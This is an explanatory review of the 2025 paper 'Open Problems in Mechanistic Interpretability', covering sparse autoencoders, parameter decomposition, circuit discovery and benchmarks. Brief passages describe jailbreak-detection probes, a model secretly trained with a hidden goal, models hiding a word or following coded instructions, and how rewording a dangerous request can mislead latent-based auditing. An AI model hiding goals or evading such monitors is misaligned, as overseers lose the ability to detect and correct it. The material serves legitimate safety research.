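# "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al., 2025): the review and its reception

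## What the review is and how it defines the field

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's unsolved problems. The paper has 29 authors from 18 organisations, including the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and universities such as MIT and Tel Aviv. They posted a preprint on 27 January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version that September. Several surveys had already covered past results, and this one was meant to identify the future directions that most deserve priority.

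Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, paid for the review and gave feedback on it. Lee Sharkey managed the project. Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing and editing and made all the figures, and every author helped draft some sections. The January version carries a notice that the text is Apollo's synthesis of the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and that it need not match the views of any one author or employer. An opinion in the review is therefore not evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind holds it. Where the text seems to support two conflicting views, the authors were probably divided.

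Both versions list Sharkey and Chughtai at Apollo, though Sharkey had already left by September. In *41*, a June episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) introduced him as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had recently left Apollo, which he co-founded. *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a 2026 page from the research mentorship programme MATS, gives his title at Goodfire as Principal Investigator. Chughtai has also moved. The research organisation FAR.AI lists him at Google DeepMind on its profile page *Bilal Chughtai*.

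### What would count as understanding a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule (turning every negative number into zero, for instance) and passes the results on. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay the same.

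The parameters usually start random. A training program compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not write the procedure the finished network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug, and they almost never know what it is. They can read every parameter, but a large model has billions of them and no comments explaining what they do.

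Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. The definition requires knowledge of mechanisms, so someone who can guess a chatbot's answers only from long experience of talking to it does not understand it in this sense. Either kind of goal is enough. No one can come close to predicting a large language model on arbitrary inputs, but a researcher who finds one component and uses it to repair one fault already meets the second part of the definition. This breadth allowed people with very different ambitions for the field to agree to it.

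The review sorts interpretability research into three threads, roughly in the order they became prominent, to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from the other two. Much early work built models that people can read by design, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. As networks grew too large for that, researchers began to study why a model had made a particular decision. This second thread typically produces attributions, such as a map of the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph an elephant. Mechanistic interpretability, the third thread, studies how a network solves a whole class of problems, such as recognising elephants, including in photographs that were not in its training data. The ability to handle new inputs is called generalisation, and the review's working definition of the field is research into the mechanisms that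 underlie it. The definition rests on the hypothesis that networks generalise by reusing the same internal computation across many cases, which researchers could then identify.

Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, while a looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. One covers any work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their method, and the broadest covers all interpretability research on AI. The term's history helps explain the confusion. Chris Olah coined it, and first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish his group's study of image networks from the pixel maps then widely used to interpret them. The group later turned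 to language models, whose internals other researchers had been studying for years under other names.

Sharkey and colleagues cite this objection and say that they mean the word in a technical sense. In practice, their usage falls between the two technical definitions. It is looser than the strictest one because they count probes as part of the field. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and it shows only a correlation until further experiments back it up. It is also unclear whether the label has won acceptance. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe money and prestige drawing language researchers towards it, while *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey from November 2025, reports that academia has not broadly adopted it and describes past complaints that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods.

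### Two ways into a network

The review divides its open problems into three groups: problems with the methods, problems in applying them, and what it calls socio-technical problems, which concern policy, the field's aims and the misuse of its results. The methods section is the longest and is organized around a contrast between two approaches.

In reverse engineering, researchers first decompose the network into simpler parts, then describe what each part does and how the parts interact, then validate the descriptions by testing whether they predict what the network will do. If a test fails, they improve the description or decompose the network differently. In concept-based interpretability, researchers pick a human concept, such as whether a statement is true, label examples of it, and search for the part of the network that tracks it. This approach avoids the difficult question of how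 a network naturally divides into parts, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

How much that drawback matters depends on how much a network's inner workings differ from human thinking, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that they can differ greatly. A model 1% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, outperforms people at guessing the next fragment of a text. Image models tend to recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and some have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These examples show that networks behave differently from people, but they don't reveal the procedures behind that behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues take their example of a fully described procedure from a very small network that does sums.

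### Addition by rotation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had learned a general method, very different from the one people learn at school.

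The network turns numbers into angles. For some whole number k, the frequency, it represents the number a as a rotation through a × k/113 of a full circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations, and the wrapping round comes free, since 113 steps make exactly k full turns and end where they began. Write w for 2πk/113. The middle of the network combines the two rotations with a standard identity,

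cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a matching one for the sine. For every candidate answer c, the last part of the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, hardly less than the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network Nanda and colleagues studied adds the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

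This example shows all three steps of reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues decomposed the network into frequencies, described what it does with them, and then tested the description. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted waves, the sum accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores, and the error on unseen pairs fell. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A researcher who had looked for a component that carries or subtracts would probably have found nothing, or something that merely correlated with carrying.

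Later work indicates that only some transformers add this way. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the number of layers and the modulus, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that networks trained under other settings learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime found every frequency present at once, which suggested a less clear algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Under the version suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out and the algorithm becomes readable. The network replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number, and adds the exponents. This supports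 Sharkey and colleagues' main point that a network can look opaque because researchers have divided it into the wrong parts, although the concept that fitted here was an old piece of human mathematics.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a model that writes essays. Mathematicians had already worked out the exact structure of modular arithmetic, but nobody has an equivalent theory of essays to check a model against. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field which studies only toy models may end up with methods that fail in the settings where safety is at stake.

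### Five goals and four axes

The authors want the methods to serve five goals:

- monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning;
- modifying their internal mechanisms so that they behave better;
- predicting how they will act in new situations, or when they will acquire new abilities;
- improving how developers train and run them;
- extracting knowledge that a model has picked up from data and that people lack.

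These goals do not all need the same kind of progress, and the review separates four axes along which methods can advance. The first is the quality of decomposition and of description, which can improve separately. An alarm for unusual mechanisms, for example, needs a good decomposition but not a description of what each mechanism does. The second is how much of the network researchers must cover. A single circuit may be enough for some purposes, but "enumerative safety", which means listing every component to show that none is dangerous, requires the whole network. The third is the range of tasks. Watching for one kind of misbehaviour is a narrow job, while a mathematical proof that a model will behave must hold for every input in its scope. The fourth is whether researchers must also study training. Some goals need only a finished model, but forecasting new abilities requires following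 how mechanisms form as the model trains.

The scheme is useful mainly because it helps readers avoid mistaking one kind of success for another. Nanda and colleagues produced a very high-quality explanation of essentially their whole network, but only for a single task. A monitor for a commercial chatbot might need only shallow descriptions of a few components, though it would have to work on whatever users type.

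### What changed between January and September

The September version has the same definitions, structure and goals. It adds a summary figure and a long table that lists the main limitations of each principal method. It also adds a call to explore "very different approaches" to breaking up networks, such as decomposing their parameters, whereas the most popular methods work on activations. Sharkey has a stake in that advice because his own team developed a parameter decomposition method, which he announced on 25 January 2025, four days before he announced the review.

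The other changes concern how much the field can achieve. In a new paragraph, the authors concede that complete reverse engineering of very large networks may never succeed. Even if researchers find the natural joints, the parts could be too complex or too numerous to use. The authors note that similar worries have led some neuroscientists to study how a neural system learns instead of the mechanisms it ends up with. In the January conclusion, they wrote that significant challenges remained before the field could achieve many of its ambitious goals, and in September they added "if they can be achieved".

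## Breaking a network into parts, and the limits of sparse dictionary learning

Reverse engineering starts by dividing a network into parts, and the obvious ones come from the network's design. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number.

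Early work studied neurons one at a time, much as neuroscientists once treated the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the brain. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. No single label fits a neuron that fires for both legal language and recipes, for example. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem in attention heads. Whole layers are no better as units, since some representations seem to span several of them, and experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that a layer is too coarse.

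A better unit might be a pattern across many neurons. If a layer computes 768 numbers for each word, those numbers define a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a pattern is a direction in that space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It can find at most 768 directions, because each must be at right angles to all the others. If the layer represents 10,000 properties of its input, the method cannot find a separate direction for each one, however much data the researchers collect.

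### Superposition and linear representation

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. In a 768-dimensional space, only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, which does little harm as long as few are active at once. The hypothesis would also explain polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, each neuron has to help represent several features.

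It is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has more neurons than it needs.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, two concepts present together as the sum of their vectors, and a more intense concept as a longer vector. The weak version applies this to some concepts and the strong version to all of them. The weak version has good support, because probes and steering typically rely on single directions and work for many concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the strong version is false for some models. An earlier form also required every feature to be one-dimensional, and counterexamples have refuted it. For example, the network that adds by rotation places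 each number on a circle, which needs two dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse dictionary learning assumes both hypotheses and tries to recover the separate directions. Its commonest form, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of activations. The matrix W turns it into a longer list z, with one entry for each latent, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary of directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from them. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second term is λ times the sum of the latents, and it pushes most of them to zero.

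A two-dimensional example shows this. It uses three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). These are the columns of D and the rows of W, and every entry of b is −0.1.

Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, so x = (0.8, 0). Then Wx is (0.8, −0.4, −0.4). Adding b gives (0.7, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU leaves z = (0.7, 0, 0). Only the first feature is active in z, as it should be, and the squared error is just 0.1² = 0.01.

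When the first two features are both active at 0.8, Wx is (0.4, 0.4, −0.8) because their directions partly oppose each other, and z is (0.3, 0.3, 0). The autoencoder still identifies the right pair but gives each feature less than half its true strength, and the squared error rises to 0.25. When all three features are active at 0.8, the arrows cancel, so the activations and latents are all zero. The squared error is also zero, although the autoencoder has missed all three features.

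So the method needs features to be sparse. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half the inputs, the figure is 57%. The three-feature case also shows that a low reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary contains the right features.

Even the first case was reconstructed as 0.7 instead of 0.8. The penalty on latents encourages this shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.16, while the shrunken one has a reconstruction error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.14, for a loss of 0.15. Several variants are designed to avoid this problem. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, and BatchTopK lets the number kept vary between inputs. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above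 it unchanged, while gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is.

Two related methods use more than one set of activations. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict a block's output from its input, and a crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers.

### Eight limits

Sharkey and colleagues list eight problems with sparse dictionary learning, starting with reconstruction error. Researchers can measure it by replacing the model's activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and checking how much worse the model performs. In one 2024 result, GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In another from the same year, GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, lost 10% of its performance with dictionaries trained on data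 for one task and 40% with dictionaries trained on the full range of text. Part of the error is predictable from the activations, so the dictionaries were missing structure as well as noise.

The second problem is that dictionaries take a lot of compute, because a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. Researchers have since built cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer. Their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues estimate that building a set for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. Fidelity also remains limited. When cross-layer transcoders replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

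Third, the method assumes linear representation in networks that are not linear. Fourth, sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability. If a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short", then "short" should activate both. Training can reduce the sparsity penalty by building the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it makes the S latent an unreliable detector. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several narrower ones, though people disagree about whether that is a fault.

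Fifth, a dictionary lists features without explaining their geometry, or how they are arranged, which can matter. In the network that adds by rotation, for example, the addition depends on the order of 113 numbers around a circle, which a list of separate numbers would leave out. Sixth, the method does not easily fit every architecture, since a representation may be spread over several attention heads.

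The seventh objection seems to me the most basic, because better training would not remove it. A network's mechanisms are in its parameters, and activations are the inputs and outputs of those mechanisms.

 Working back from latents to parameters takes a further round of analysis, which is laborious and can depend on the data.

Finally, the dictionary may lack the concept a researcher needs. In one case, a single latent tracked grammaticality more accurately than the dataset's official labels did, but more often no small set of latents captures the concept. Dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. If the latents depend on the data used to train the dictionary, they are probably not the network's basic units.

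Later work on random seeds strengthens that suspicion. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a dictionary on the same data with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents. Common, clear features tend to reappear, and rare ones vary most. This is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may well be rare.

### Tests on practical tasks

A flawed dictionary could still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tested them on new ones. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations performed almost perfectly and beat the probes built on latents. The team had expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns,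 and so to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Because of this result and parallel work, they cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, finding poor-quality datasets and training probes that read several words at once, but simple methods without autoencoders then achieved similar results. Newer designs had reduced reconstruction error, but the researchers add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this measure may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both concentrate on probing.

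In December 2025, the DeepMind team said it had lost time by judging dictionaries on error and sparsity instead of on tasks. It still considered dictionaries powerful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. For example, latents had helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or place, and uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, though plain semantic search also did well at the second task. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that supervised methods usually work better when there are labelled examples of a known concept, and that autoencoders are better suited to exploration.

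### Splitting the parameters instead

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, responded to the seventh limit by decomposing the parameters directly. This is the method from Sharkey's own team. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Removing those weights should change nothing on inputs where the fact is irrelevant. The method searches for such removable pieces:

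1. Treat all the network's parameters as one long list, and create many component lists of the same length. Train them to add up to the original.
2. For each input, estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. Run the network with only the top few components, and train them to reproduce the original output.
4. Penalise complicated components, so that each does as little as possible.

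Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy models, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by using much smaller components. It also replaced the fixed "top few" rule with a learned estimate of which components matter, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

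Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach to a small language model with a method called VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates each piece's importance, between 0 and 1, at every position in the text. Turning down or off any combination of pieces with importance 0 should not affect the output.

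That last condition matters because the effects of two pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and a weaker test would wrongly count both as unused. Nobody can check every combination, so VPD searches for the ones that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 of its matrices, leaving out the ones that convert words to and from activations. About 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 active at each position. Many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, so the method also made some progress on the sixth limit. The researchers used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

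With all the pieces on, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This figure fell to 12% with only the pieces of non-zero importance. Because late training brings only small gains, the 12% figure corresponds to a rise in prediction loss from just 2.71 to 2.94. The 10% figure for GPT-4 should be read with the same caution, and it came from replacing a single layer.

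Robustness is a weaker point for VPD. The divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations to 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but VPD falls far short of it. VPD beat transcoders at balancing accuracy against the number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the methods shared the same training objectives.

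Larger models have proved difficult for VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B and one from Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22, where guessing would score 0.20, while their own method, ASPD, scored 0.62 and 0.57. ASPD trains each piece to reproduce the output of its own matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass back through the rest of the model. It also ties each piece to a sparse feature of the activations.

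ASPD's inventors ran the comparison themselves, though VPD stayed near chance on the larger models even when they tried a setting more favourable to it. ASPD's gains also involve trade-offs, because it depends on the same kind of sparse encoder as dictionary learning and drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues have applied it to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, but only to single matrices in the larger models.

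### Building networks that come apart more easily

Developers could instead train a network to be easier to take apart. In one early attempt, SoLU, strongly active neurons suppressed the others in their layer. More neurons became interpretable, but the suppressed ones still carried many mixed features at low strength, and a later step that rescaled the activations amplified those features. Sharkey and colleagues were referring to this kind of result when they warned that superposition can "sneak through".

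OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers limit the connections between neurons. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and researchers can isolate small circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a task.

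Sparser models perform worse at a given size. Making them larger improves the trade-off, but Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult, and that training them takes much more compute than usual. The approach also explains only the models it produces, not existing commercial ones. A less drastic option is to fine-tune a trained model so that each attention head attends to fewer words, which has kept performance close to the original model's.

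### The missing definition of a feature

Sharkey and colleagues considered how to define a feature one of the field's most significant open questions, since no existing definition was satisfactory. They hoped that theories of why networks generalise might identify a network's natural units, but none had yet produced units that interpretability researchers could readily use.

Barez and colleagues now define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Researchers can use this definition to test a candidate feature, but not to determine how many features a network has or where one ends and the next begins. Several different structures could also meet the definition for the same concept. For example, a model may represent refusal in other ways besides a direction that makes it refuse requests.

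Mathematicians have established conditions under which dictionary learning recovers the true directions, assuming that such directions exist. Roughly, the directions must not overlap too much, but in large language models they probably do. Some researchers now fine-tune models to reduce this overlap, which changes the network so that dictionary learning has a unique solution.

Braun and colleagues propose instead that the right parts are those that give the shortest complete description of what the network does on each input. VPD's training objectives follow the same idea, but Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best ones. They also note that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

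## Explaining the parts, testing the explanations and using them

Once researchers have split a network into parts, they still have to work out what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between describing a part by what activates it and describing it by what it changes later in the network. They prefer descriptions that cover both.

### What activates a part and what it changes

The simplest way to explain a part of a network is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the passages that activate the part most strongly, and look for what they share. If a latent's top passages are all about court rulings, it probably has something to do with law. But people tend to see categories they already have in mind, and in one study of BERT, an early Google language model, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.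 People also find plausible patterns in arbitrarily chosen directions, so a convincing label does not prove that a direction is a real unit of the network.

Top passages only show what accompanies an activation. Attribution methods try to measure what causes it, often using the gradient, the rate at which the activation would change if an input changed slightly. Estimates based on the gradient can be very inaccurate for larger changes. Suppose a neuron turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input rises from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. A method called integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

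Other methods examine a part's effects. A transformer's last step turns its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to activations from an earlier layer to show which words would score highest at that point. This captures the activations' direct effect on the output but not their effects through later layers.

Activation patching also captures indirect effects. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show what the prompts have in common. Some part of the network may represent that the answer is a city, but its activation is the same in both runs, so swapping it changes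 nothing. Finding that part would take a different pair of prompts, such as one about France's capital and one about its currency.

Probes start from a concept instead of a part. Suppose a network sorts film reviews into good and bad, and a probe can tell from its activations whether a review uses British or American spelling. The network may never use that information, and erasing it might leave every verdict unchanged. A more powerful probe doesn't help, because it only gets better at extracting whatever information is there. Probes can also pick up accidental patterns, since there are so many activations to choose from. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the network. When a probe is used as an alarm, a correlation may be enough if it holds on new inputs, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

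### Finding circuits

Circuit discovery combines several of these tools. A much-studied example is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a task that the model can do, and a dataset of examples.
2. Decompose the network into a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, though some researchers use latents, and the edges are the connections between them.
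3. Find the relevant subgraph by patching in activations from altered sentences and keeping the nodes and edges that affect the answer.
4. Guess what each remaining part does, design an experiment to test the guess, and repeat until the explanation holds up. Published papers usually present only the final version.
5. Validate the whole circuit. It should behave like the full network (faithfulness), contain nothing unnecessary (minimality) and leave out nothing important (completeness).

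Sharkey and colleagues find six faults in this procedure. The first is that people define the task, and the network may not treat the chosen examples as a single task. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that performance varied widely between inputs within a task, so a circuit can match the network well on average and badly on a particular sentence. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes the method look more general than it is. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have been less successful.

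Another weakness is that attention heads and latents are both imperfect ways to divide a network. Faithfulness scores are often low and depend on how researchers do the patching. In large models, patching each connection separately takes too long, so researchers use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Because it relies on gradients, it can make the same mistake as in the example of the neuron with an input of −1.

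Finally, some parts act as backups that take over when another part fails, so removing either one alone can seem harmless. Other parts make the correct answer less likely, and a search for parts that improve performance will miss them even though they belong to the mechanism.

### Tests of an explanation

According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers in the field have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions. They describe a series of tests, which become roughly more demanding:

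- predicting when a part will activate, and what will happen if someone removes it;
- explaining unusual failures, or constructing an input that fools the network;
- building a replacement by hand, as researchers did for the curve detectors in an image network;
- recovering the right answer in a toy network whose mechanism people wrote themselves;
- using the explanation for a practical job, such as debugging a classifier;
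- doing that job better than competing methods, on real tasks that nobody picked to make the method look good.

Interpretability methods have rarely passed the last test, which produced the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on probing tasks. The first test can be too easy. Language models now write descriptions of latents and score them by how well the descriptions predict activations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding that dictionaries get similar scores whether they are trained on networks with random parameters or learned ones.

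Benchmarks allow researchers to compare whole methods instead of single explanations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. To score a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from an altered input and calculated

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)).

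Here m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. If m is 5 for the full network, 1 with every part replaced and 4 for the circuit, then f is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections. One of their two summary scores is the average distance between f and 1, so a lower score is better.

Random circuits scored around 0.7. The best method overall, attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task, depending on the model, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 small, with a score of 0.02, and poorly on Qwen-2.5, with 0.49. The team had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it requires so much computation. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many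 together. The fast approximations' scores are encouraging, but they summarise a whole dataset, so they do not settle Miller and colleagues' objection about single inputs.

The other half of the benchmark concerns variables inside a hypothesised algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. A researcher takes the features thought to represent the carry and replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

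Distributed alignment search, which uses such experiments to learn the relevant directions, was the best method overall. Latents from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. For the variable recording the correct answer's position in a science question, the best layer of Gemma-2 2B gave a match of 88% with distributed alignment search, 80% with neurons and 70% with latents. For the carry in addition, distributed alignment search reached only 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma. Either it had failed to isolate the carry, or these models do not add the way people learn at school.

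Later entrants improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables. Their added flexibility calls for some caution, because a sufficiently powerful translation between activations and concepts might perform computations that the network does not.

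### A formal bound on the gap

Empirical tests cannot cover every input, so Ladner and Althoff tried to prove a limit on how far a dictionary or transcoder can depart from the model it is meant to explain. They were concerned that a safety auditor might read the latents that a request about culturing a pathogen activates, while a reworded request activates latents for workplace culture instead.

They first measured the overlap between the 20 most active latents before and after rewording, dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number in either. Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, or about 8 or 9 shared latents. A full paraphrase reduced it to 0.05, or about 2. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder was more stable, with an overlap of 0.62 after a single synonym.

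The formal result concerns reconstruction. For a set H of possible activations at one layer, Ladner and Althoff look for a number δ such that

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ δ for every x in H,

which means that no entry of the reconstruction x̂ is off by more than δ. For transcoders, they compare the predicted and actual outputs of the MLP instead. An attack that searches for bad cases gives a lower bound on the worst error, and a verification program proves an upper bound.

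In layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a typical bound below 1 for the autoencoder. Rewording can change the model's own activations by similar amounts, so this bound is not especially small. The gap grew in later layers. The errors found by attack grew too, so the verifier's loose bounds were not the only reason. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents that they would survive rewording. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

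The proof depends on the set H, which they construct by running reworded sentences through the model, collecting the activations at a layer, and including every point between them. They do not prove that every rewording lands inside H. Joining the layers into a proof about the whole model would require larger sets, about five times larger at layer 6. A small δ would not show that the labels on the latents are correct, either. The paper's title is harsher than its results, which include a large improvement from retraining, but the results are a good reason not to trust a list of latents from a single wording of a request.

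### Models that describe activations in words

Another approach is to have a language model describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. They add the activations to placeholder words early in the oracle's computation and then ask a question in plain English. In training, the oracles learned to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

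The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden information. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that used only the models' outputs. But the oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that they can also answer by reconstructing the surrounding text and reasoning from that. This makes it hard to tell how much they add to simply reading the text.

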